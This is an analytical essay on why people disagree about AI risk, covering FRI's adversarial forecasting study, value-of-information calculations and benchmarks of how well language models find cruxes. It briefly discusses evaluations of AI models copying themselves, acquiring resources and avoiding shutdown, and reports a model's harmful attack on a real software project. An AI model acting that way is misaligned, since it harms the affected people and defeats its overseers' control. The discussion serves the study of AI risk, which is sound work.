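Two people could watch the same AI do the same work and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion was coming, because they assume different things about how much research time goes to tasks AI can speed up. Suppose AI makes some parts of research ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish. If the faster parts used to take up 95% of the time, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 6.9. If they took up 50%, it speeds up by a factor of only 1.8.

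Progress in 2026 has made this assumption much more important. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a statement saying the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This is very hard to reconcile with Hanson's expectation of centuries, and it makes the timing in "AI 2027" look more plausible than it did to many critics. But the statement also says it is hard to predict how much automation will accelerate progress, which is what the two groups disagreed about.

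Progress since 2020 fits Shah's picture fairly well. It has come through a long series of increasingly capable models from companies with enormous amounts of computing power, and no one has made a sudden leap on a laptop. But for most of that time people did the research, so the smooth trend is weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most of it.

### Why settling one disagreement changes so little

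In each of these disputes, one background assumption supports several opinions. Someone who changes their mind about one will usually keep the others, because the assumption still supports them. If Omar learned that a particular model was too weak to do harm, he might agree with Ruth about releasing it, but he would distrust the tests as much as before.

Wentworth and Christiano once argued at length about whether single-hose portable air conditioners are badly designed. Suppose that Wentworth's view implies that 80% of household goods have serious hidden flaws, that Christiano's implies 20%, and that a reader is 95% sure Christiano is right. Conclusive proof that the air conditioners are bad would only reduce this to 83%. The reader could reasonably treat them as an exception, especially since neither man chose the example at random. But if researchers investigated ten randomly chosen goods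 and found serious flaws in eight, the reader's confidence in Christiano's view would fall below 1%.

People who want to test a background assumption should therefore look at many of its consequences, preferably ones neither side picked. This is harder when the assumption is about a sudden leap in AI, which might happen only once. The nearest equivalent may be for several AI companies to measure how much their research speeds up as they automate more of it.

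## How much of the disagreement identified cruxes explain

Finding a crux only helps if resolving it would shift people's views. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to measure how much various discoveries would shift the views of people on both sides of the argument about AI risk.

In FRI's earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments and had incentives to be persuasive, but neither moved the other much. Some readers thought the superforecasters hadn't understood the case for concern, and others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who already agreed with them.

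FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more support. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

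### Eight weeks of discussion

FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Since FRI picked people who disagreed strongly, the study can help explain their disagreement but can't show how common either view is.

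The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum and had a one-on-one call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator, much as in double crux. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

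Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was mostly not due to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited regulation or the growing concern about AI risk that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Only one explicitly credited the forum discussions, which had made an AI takeover with human survivors seem more likely.

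### What an answer is worth

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes on, and four that they spent about an hour on. All but one would have an answer by around 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated the implied chance of catastrophe if the answer was "no".

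They could do this because a consistent person's current forecast is an average of the forecasts they would make after each answer. Call the catastrophe U and the crux C:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U, given C) + P(not C) × P(U, given not C)

It follows that nobody should expect their forecast to rise or fall on average. During the project, one sceptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised this meant their forecast was probably already too low, and multiplied it by ten.

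People can still expect to move a long way in one direction or the other. Value of information measures how far:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U, given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U, given not C), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability differs from another:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is the right probability, D(p, q) is how much a forecaster's average score would improve by using p instead of q, under a common scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. (CruxBench, a test of how well language models find cruxes, uses the same measure.)

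Their main example is a person who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and has a crux with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower their forecast to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. With logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits, the calculation is:

| Answer | Chance | D, in bits | Chance × D |
|---|---|---|---|
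| Yes | 20% | 0.178 | 0.036 |
| No | 80% | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Total | | | 0.042 |

(The last column doesn't quite add up because of rounding.) Someone who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 25% would gain 0.811 bits from finding out for certain whether it will happen, which is the most they could learn about it. The crux therefore provides 0.042 / 0.811, or about 5%, of that maximum. The FRI report uses base-10 logarithms, which change the two amounts to 0.0127 and 0.244 but leave the ratio the same.

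The result is low, even though one answer could cut the person's forecast by three quarters, because they think that answer is unlikely and the likelier one would hardly move them. The example is fairly generous, since it corresponds to the median concerned participant's own best question, which was worth 5.29% of an oracle. The sceptics' equivalent was 9.53%, though they had much less uncertainty to begin with. The best single question FRI found for the concerned group as a whole was worth a median of 2.43%, and the best for the sceptics was worth 1.15%. These figures leave out a question about economic growth by 2070, which was worth more to the concerned group.

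### Questions that move only one side

The table shows each group's median forecasts for six of the questions. FRI took each median separately, so a row doesn't describe any one person.

| What might happen by 2030 | Chance of "yes" (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
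| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
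| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. If the alignment researchers became much less worried, so would the concerned group, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people they trusted had changed their minds, convincing new evidence must have appeared, and mostly weren't planning to copy their peers. The answers therefore show whose judgement a person trusts, but reveal little about why they hold their view or what evidence would change it.

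Otherwise, the concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether anything could kill everyone and whether AI would really seek power. The groups can therefore easily talk past each other. A long debate about whether alignment is solvable could settle the concerned group's biggest uncertainty without changing the sceptics' views, because they mostly doubt that an unaligned AI would exterminate humanity.

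Learning the answers to some popular questions would not have changed the median person's view in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow unusually fast before 2030 and whether the US government would require safety tests. The wording of some questions may have been a problem, though. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from shutdown. But a question about whether researchers would publish at least four examples of it would not have changed the median view in either group, partly because some participants thought weak examples would be easy to produce.

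### How far the best shared crux would close the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. FRI therefore used a second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much a pair's disagreement would shrink on average once they knew the answer. It measures the disagreement between forecasts p and q as the divergence in both directions, J = D(p, q) + D(q, p). Then:

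VOD = J now − (c × J if yes + (1 − c) × J if no)

Here c is the pair's combined estimate of the chance of a "yes", calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. The pair should end up closer together if the VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative.

FRI calculated this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The METR question was the best shared crux for 49 pairs, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, while no other question was best for more than seven. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael:

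| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The combined chance of a "yes" is about 22%, and the formula gives a 5.35% reduction in disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and report an expected gap of 21.48 points. But the 5.35% is a reduction in J, which is on a different scale from the gap. Averaging the two possible gaps gives about 21.7 points, so the best shared crux would narrow the gap by about one point.

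If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. Their views would get closer only if METR did not find the abilities, which would make Yael less worried.

Yael shouldn't expect the gap to narrow on average. By Yael's own estimate of a 31.5% chance of a "yes", the expected gap is still 22.7 points. By Blake's estimate of 15%, it is 20.9 points. The improvement comes from combining their estimates, which assumes that Yael is somewhat too confident that METR will find something. Even on that assumption, the best crux in the study offers very little convergence.

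Answering the question about alignment researchers is expected to increase disagreement. In the median pair for this question, Riley, the concerned participant, starts at 30% and would move to 15% on a "yes" or 33.8% on a "no". The sceptic is close to zero and wouldn't move. Both think a "no" is more likely, so their disagreement is expected to grow by about 10%.

### Why a single decisive question is unlikely

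The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that if two people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one existed they would already disagree less. This makes sense when both people expect a similar answer to the question, since they will already have taken that answer into account.

In principle, a single crux can explain nearly all of a disagreement. In an invented example in the FRI report, Alice thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance. Both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and to below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob thinks is 44% likely. Learning the answer would remove about 99% of their disagreement.

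Unlike Alice and Bob, the real participants disagreed mostly about what METR's findings would mean. The two groups did differ on whether METR would find the abilities, with median probabilities of 1% and 25%. But even if METR found them, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only to 1%, still far below the concerned group's estimate if METR found nothing. A finding can't settle this disagreement by itself because its meaning depends on a person's background model, just as Ruth and Omar needed an assumption about unsafe models to interpret the same test results.

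The forecasts also limit how much the sceptics could expect to change their minds. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it above 1%.

All these numbers are quite fragile. In ten-minute forecasts, the median forecast among concerned participants was that two disasters caused by AI, the second worse than the first, would raise the risk to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the same question, the median forecast was that the disasters would lower the risk to 17%, perhaps because people would respond to the warning. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project partly because of how society was responding to AI. People may not be good at predicting what would change their minds. With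 only 11 people in each group, most of the differences in rank between questions could also be due to chance.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues used the project to assess four explanations for the groups' disagreement. One is that they hadn't engaged with each other or understood each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone would be hard. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was difficult and that competition would make companies careless.

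The FRI report's summary calls this "moderate" evidence against the explanation, while its conclusion calls it "strong" evidence. "Moderate" seems right, because it's much easier to repeat an argument than to see why someone else finds it convincing. Some participants still thought the other group misunderstood them.

The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. This seems to be only a small part of the explanation, since any one crux would explain roughly 5–10% of the disagreement at best. Nobody can add these percentages together, because FRI didn't ask what participants would think if several questions all came out the same way. Ten answers might explain much more than one, or they might mostly repeat the same information.

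FRI found more support for a disagreement about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

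The groups gave similar chances of AI causing something terrible over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The concerned group thought nearly all the danger would come before 2100, whereas the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

The totals combine very different outcomes, so similar totals can come from very different models and make this look like a disagreement about timing. The concerned group's median probability that AI will deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was about 0.02%. For people using AI to make life miserable for most of humanity, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%.

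A commenter on FRI's summary objected to its focus on extinction, which they thought was about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. A looser definition would explain some, but not most, of the gap. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

### Trust in theoretical arguments

The last explanation is that the groups have different worldviews that affect much more than AI. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned group was more likely to start from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone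 or that people would survive alongside something much smarter than themselves.

The sceptics also doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were much use for predicting the future, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight and trusted historical base rates less. One concerned participant, Teshi, observed that the two sides were making the same kind of argument in opposite directions. Sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, as Carlsmith does, while concerned people list what must go right for it to survive, as Soares does, and each side thinks its full list is unlikely to come true.

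This may explain why even careful discussion changed so little. A sceptic can accept another reason from Teshi to think that one step is likely and still distrust the whole chain. If the sceptic points out another step that might fail, Teshi will still think that survival needs just as many steps.

Some of the forecasts fit this explanation. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2% but wouldn't change the sceptics' estimate. A practical demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold. However, the two groups' answers to the alignment question could differ for reasons other than trust in theory. Someone who already thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe has little reason to be reassured by a solution, and the concerned group would have chosen the experts who judged the solution.

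Rosenberg and colleagues inferred worldviews from what participants wrote, and from the fact that people who understood each other's arguments still disagreed. They didn't test worldviews directly. Professional training, personality or loyalty to a group could have produced some of the same results, and the researchers say they don't know why the two groups reason so differently.

### Where the leading crux stands in 2026

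The answer to the METR question will be "yes" only if METR or a similar group concludes by the end of 2030 that leading models can make workable plans for copying themselves, acquire the resources they need, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The evaluators can base this conclusion on realistic tests, without waiting for a model to escape.

Mythos 5's attack on a real software project is relevant but doesn't meet these conditions. It shows that the model took harmful action in the outside world, but not that it could copy itself or resist shutdown. METR also attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities. It probably wouldn't have done so if it had found that they had all three abilities, though it reviewed only one company.

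A "yes" before 2030 would probably start a new argument. In the FRI project, some concerned participants said it would worry them more because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Others said it would reassure them by showing that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time. A sceptic, James, pointed out that the models might only barely have the abilities and might never use them to harm anyone. FRI could reduce the confusion by asking participants now how they would react to several specific versions of the finding, such as a model that copies itself in a test but is easy to switch off.

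### When safety researchers disagree with each other

The FRI study compared people from opposite camps, but people who all work on AI safety also disagree about what would help. Baig, Joren and Benton studied this disagreement in *TASTE* (Anthropic, August 2026) while building a test of whether AI models can judge safety research proposals.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers read each set of three, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each could revise their scores and confidence.

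Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking one researcher's preference between two proposals and checking whether the researchers in the other pair shared it. Two people who convinced each other of something idiosyncratic therefore wouldn't raise the measured agreement. Random choices would agree about half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
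|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgements, agreement didn't rise after discussion. The increase from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues emphasise compares all the judgements before discussion with only the most confident ones afterwards. The 68% comes from 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, and these aren't all the same judgements that researchers were confident about before. Discussion might have improved some judgements, or helped researchers notice which ones they shouldn't be confident about. Either would be useful, even though it wouldn't bring the whole group closer together.

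Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
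| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work account for about a third of the disagreements, and a short conversation should resolve many of these. Different expectations and priorities account for 44%, and are probably much harder to resolve. Different expectations alone account for 23%, and are the closest to the hidden cruxes in public arguments about alignment. For example, a researcher might give a proposal a low score because they expect its method to fail on more capable models, while their colleague sees only the score. These shares are rough because they depend on how the language model classified each conversation.

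For the test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these judgements 77% of the time, based on comparing scores drawn at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair. When they used only researchers who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covered only 50 of the 92 pairs. Both figures overstate how often safety researchers agree in general, because the pairs were chosen for having a clear favourite.

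Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, matching the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The other models did no better than chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank most of the models.

The models' mistakes weren't all due to a different view of what makes good research. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its original question, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where this was less of a problem.

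Baig and colleagues also showed the models examples of the researchers' earlier judgements, which helped some models but not others. In their written explanations, the models often relied on simple rules, such as checking which techniques a researcher seemed to like. Such a rule might predict the researcher's next score, but it doesn't identify why the researcher expects those techniques to work.

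## How well language models find cruxes

Double crux, argument maps and studies like FRI's all take a lot of skilled labour. A language model that reliably found cruxes would greatly reduce that labour. But finding a crux can mean several different tasks, and a model might be good at one and bad at the others. Suppose Ruth and Omar are about to argue about releasing another AI system. Before they start, a model could name the questions likely to divide them. Once each has written a memo, it could extract the assumptions on which the memos differ. If Lena then objects to Ruth's memo, it could judge whether the objection challenges anything that Ruth's conclusion depends on.

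### Cruxes in a model's own forecasts

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested naming and extraction on forecasts by language models. A model that makes the same forecast several times will reason a little differently in each run. The paper counts a question as a crux if the runs answer it differently and the answer could have changed their conclusions. One forecast was about whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. If every run assumed that the airline had plenty of cash, the airline's cash would not count as a crux, even if the conclusion depended heavily on it.

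The researchers used 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. For the basketball games, the test went like this:

1. A forecasting system writes three scouting reports on each team, from the viewpoints of a traditional analyst, a statistical forecaster and a specialist in matchups.
2. A language model forecasts the game nine times. Each run reads one report on each team, in a different combination.
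3. The same model reads all six reports and names, in advance, the questions on which the forecasts will take different sides. This gives 63 to 86 cruxes per game.
4. The model also compares the finished forecasts two at a time, 36 pairs in all, and looks for factual premises on which they disagree. This gives 137 to 197 cruxes per game.
5. The researchers draw 25 cruxes at random from each list. A program groups together cruxes that ask the same thing, meaning that the answer to one would settle the other.
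6. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists.

The overlap means little by itself, because a crux that matches nothing forms a group of one, which can't contain cruxes from both lists. Reber and colleagues therefore kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels that recorded which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes on each list, the chance that a group ends up with both labels depends only on its size:

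| Cruxes in the group | Chance of both labels after a shuffle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 95% |

The average overlap was 13.4% in the basketball games, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For the Metaculus events, it was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. The overlap was lower than the shuffled figure in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events.

The shuffled figure is roughly the overlap to expect if both lists came from the same source. It is therefore closer to a target than to a minimum, and a score below it is not necessarily worse than guessing. When the researchers split the list from the basketball comparisons into two halves and scored one against the other, the overlap was just above the shuffled figure. The lower overlap between the original two lists means that they are mostly about different things.

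For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux named in advance was "Does free-throw performance become a decisive factor?" A comparison of two forecasts found a disagreement about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The turnover count is on record, and the forecasts may have differed only because one of them drew on a report that mentioned it. A model that had read all six reports would have had little reason to list it as uncertain.

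The Metaculus events don't have this problem, but the model that named their cruxes saw only the text of the question, while the forecasting runs searched the web. In the Frontier case, the runs differed over the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines, and over a bankruptcy-risk score they had found online. So the model may have missed cruxes in the two settings for different reasons, neither of which has much to do with how well it understands its own reasoning.

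Vague wording explains only part of the gap. In the basketball games, 91% of the cruxes from comparisons stated a specific value, such as a team's turnover rate, compared with 32% of those named in advance. When the researchers asked for equally specific cruxes, the gap shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points, but only because the shuffled figure fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%.

### Reading one argument or many

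Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better than naming them in advance. For basketball, the overlap with the cruxes found by comparing forecasts was 18.8%, against a shuffled figure of 25.1%. On Metaculus, a single run did about as well as the shuffled figure. Even so, the model found only 28.6% of the comparison cruxes from a single basketball forecast.

The number of distinct cruxes in basketball forecasts kept growing with more runs, from about four after two runs to 28 after nine, with no sign of levelling off. For Metaculus events, the number seemed to settle at about five. An analyst who reads one chain of reasoning, however carefully, will therefore probably miss questions that the same model could have answered differently.

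Models were also at most slightly better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model's forecasts.

Reber and colleagues are confident about the direction of their results but not the size. When they drew a second set of advance cruxes, the Metaculus gap changed by about ten points. Most of the models were small and cheap, all the tasks were forecasts, and nobody tested whether the extracted cruxes would help a person decide anything. The scoring also counts every crux equally, so the cruxes the model missed may have been mostly trivial.

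A less obvious weakness is in the matching. The researchers checked their grouping program against another language model's verdicts on 2,000 pairs of cruxes. That model found 34 matches, only three of which were between cruxes from different lists. The overlap depends on matches between lists, and three are far too few to show how often the program misses one.

The definition itself is a bigger problem for hidden cruxes, because comparing runs can't reveal an assumption that every run shares. If a model argued 30 times for releasing an AI system, and each time assumed that an unsafe system would fail its tests, the comparison would never reveal Ruth's 5%. Cottier and Shah's diagram had the same limitation, since it left out premises that nobody around them disputed.

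### How much models' arguments vary

How serious this is depends on how many different arguments models produce. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models from different companies write essays for 195 debates that the *New York Times* had put to invited contributors, then compared the main arguments. Among the human essays, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, meaning that no other contributor made substantially the same one, compared with 3.4% among the models' essays.

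One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated arguments that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop aiming for total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Others wrote about the religious meaning of purification, or about how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

Asking the models for variety helped, but a typical model still recovered only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together recovered 74%. They found nearly every argument that several people had made, but only 68% of those that just one person had made.

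The newspaper presumably chose its contributors partly because they would disagree, so ordinary people's arguments are probably less varied than theirs. But the arguments that models tend to miss are the most useful for finding hidden cruxes. Someone with an unusual view may be the only person in a debate to question what everyone else assumes, as Marcus the engineer did when he doubted that a clever AI could have bad goals. Using several models should help a little, but including arguments that people wrote would probably help more.

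### CruxBench and the value of a crux

Reber and colleagues asked whether models find the right cruxes, but did not measure how much each crux matters. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a "yes" bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Some of the CruxBench researchers work at FRI, and the paper adapts the value-of-information measure from FRI's study of AI risk.

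They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, leaving out sports, cryptocurrency and the weather. For each question, a language model read up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that should have an answer within a given 30-day period. A second model worked out the answer and when it became known. The researchers then compared the average market price over the 24 hours before that moment, p, with the average over the 24 hours after, p′. The crux's score was D(p′, p), the divergence that FRI used, measured in bits. A crux with no clear answer scored zero.

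FRI had to ask people how they would react to each possible answer. A market shows how bettors actually reacted, but only to the answer that occurred. One crux's score is therefore a poor measure of its value, so Dai and colleagues rely on each model's average score.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score, 0.016 bits, which is equivalent to a market moving from 50% to about 57%. A crux whose answer arrived at a random moment would have scored 0.007 bits (a move from 50% to about 55%), and one whose answer coincided with the largest price movement in the period would have scored 0.129 bits (a move from 50% to about 71%). Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, but the other five models did not.

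The best model therefore achieved about an eighth of what was possible in hindsight. That comparison is a bit unfair because the largest movement in a month may come from an event that nobody could have foreseen. FRI found that single questions chosen by people also tend to be worth little.

The cruxes still improved forecasts. Dai and colleagues gave three other models a crux and its eventual answer, then asked them to forecast the main question. Cruxes from Opus 4.6 reduced their average Brier score, a measure of error in which zero is perfect, from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from GPT-5.4 helped much less, perhaps because many were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without being much evidence of what will happen.

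### Why the wording matters

One of the CruxBench questions was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The two cruxes look almost the same, and they score 0.92 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity.

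The market moved sharply after police arrested two suspects on 25 October, so Opus 4.6's crux scored 0.135 bits. Formal charges followed four days later, when the market price already reflected most of the news, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

This example partly reflects how CruxBench scores cruxes. At the start of the period, someone who wanted to know about the jewels might have found the answers to the two cruxes nearly equally useful. DeepSeek's crux scored badly because, after the arrests, the market already reflected most of what the crux's answer would reveal. But small differences in wording can also change the answer. Among pairs of closely similar cruxes that both gave a numerical threshold, 84% had different thresholds and 24% had different answers.

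The wording of FRI's question about instrumental convergence may have caused a similar problem. A model that finds the right topic therefore still has to word a question that captures the disagreement.

### Judging what an objection hits

Judging an objection should be easier than naming a crux, because the argument and the objection are already on the page, while a crux has to be chosen from an unlimited number of questions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a collection of texts that each defend a position, with hand-rated objections to each. It now has 1,461 objections to 560 positions, on subjects including philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Experts in these subjects often can't agree on the right conclusion but may still agree on whether an argument is good.

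Two of the seven ratings are directly relevant to cruxes. Centrality is how much a position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (it would fail entirely). Strength is how well the objection refutes those claims. An objection with a centrality of 1 therefore attacks something the position requires, which is close to a crux in the strict sense.

The instructions for raters also cover arguments with more than one support. If someone gives X and Y independent 50% chances of being true, and either would establish Z, they should give Z a 75% chance. Refuting X lowers this to 50%, a fall of one third, so an objection to X alone has a centrality of about 1/3. An objection to both X and Y, which together form what Tyre calls a conjunctive crux, has a centrality of 1.

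In one example from the dataset, the task is to find a hidden premise. Many philosophers believe that facts alone can't imply a moral conclusion. The position tries to refute them:

- One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so the objection that it already contains an "ought" is wrong. Three raters gave that objection an average strength of 0.03. All three gave full marks for strength to the objection that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Both objections are that the argument has a hidden moral premise, and both got a centrality of 1, but only the second is right about where that premise is. Claude Opus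 4 rated the mistaken objection 0.9 overall.

Centrality and strength are often hard to separate. Suppose someone objects that a voting system fails an "extremely important" test, but the test turns out not to matter. The objection could count as a weak attack on something central or a strong attack on something unimportant. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters and models on the product of the two ratings rather than on centrality alone. This is sensible, but it means LMCA doesn't measure how well models judge centrality, the part that matters most for finding cruxes.

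Some questions in the American law school admission test come closer, because they ask which of several statements an argument assumes. Cooper and colleagues adapted a few of them for LMCA, but say that most such questions are about unsuitable subjects.

### How much experts agree, and how close models come

Emery Cooper rated nearly all the objections, so a model's score depends heavily on one person's judgement. To check this, four to six people independently rated about 50 of them and then spent seven or eight hours discussing the results. Only three large disagreements remained, about how to interpret a text, how convincing an intuition was, and whether the author had already allowed for the objection.

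Discussion did not raise overall agreement in TASTE, but Baig and colleagues compared people who had talked in separate pairs. The LMCA raters all talked to one another, which makes agreement easier to reach. They also judged finished arguments, while the researchers in TASTE judged proposals for work not yet done.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The rest comes from two tests. One checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example by asking for the probability of A and, separately, of A and B together. The other consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. On the index, 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect score on every test. The researchers estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 91, because human ratings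 are noisy.

Anthropic's Opus 5 scored highest on LMCA, at 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling in about a year. Opus 5 did no better than chance on TASTE, so judging a written argument seems to be quite different from predicting experts' preferences about research.

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. A model could therefore do fairly well by noticing that an objection is muddled or factually wrong, without working out what the position depends on. Recognising writing style may also help, because in the 2025 version long objections by the researchers were almost always strong, while long objections by language models tended to be weak.

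### Tools for conversations and texts

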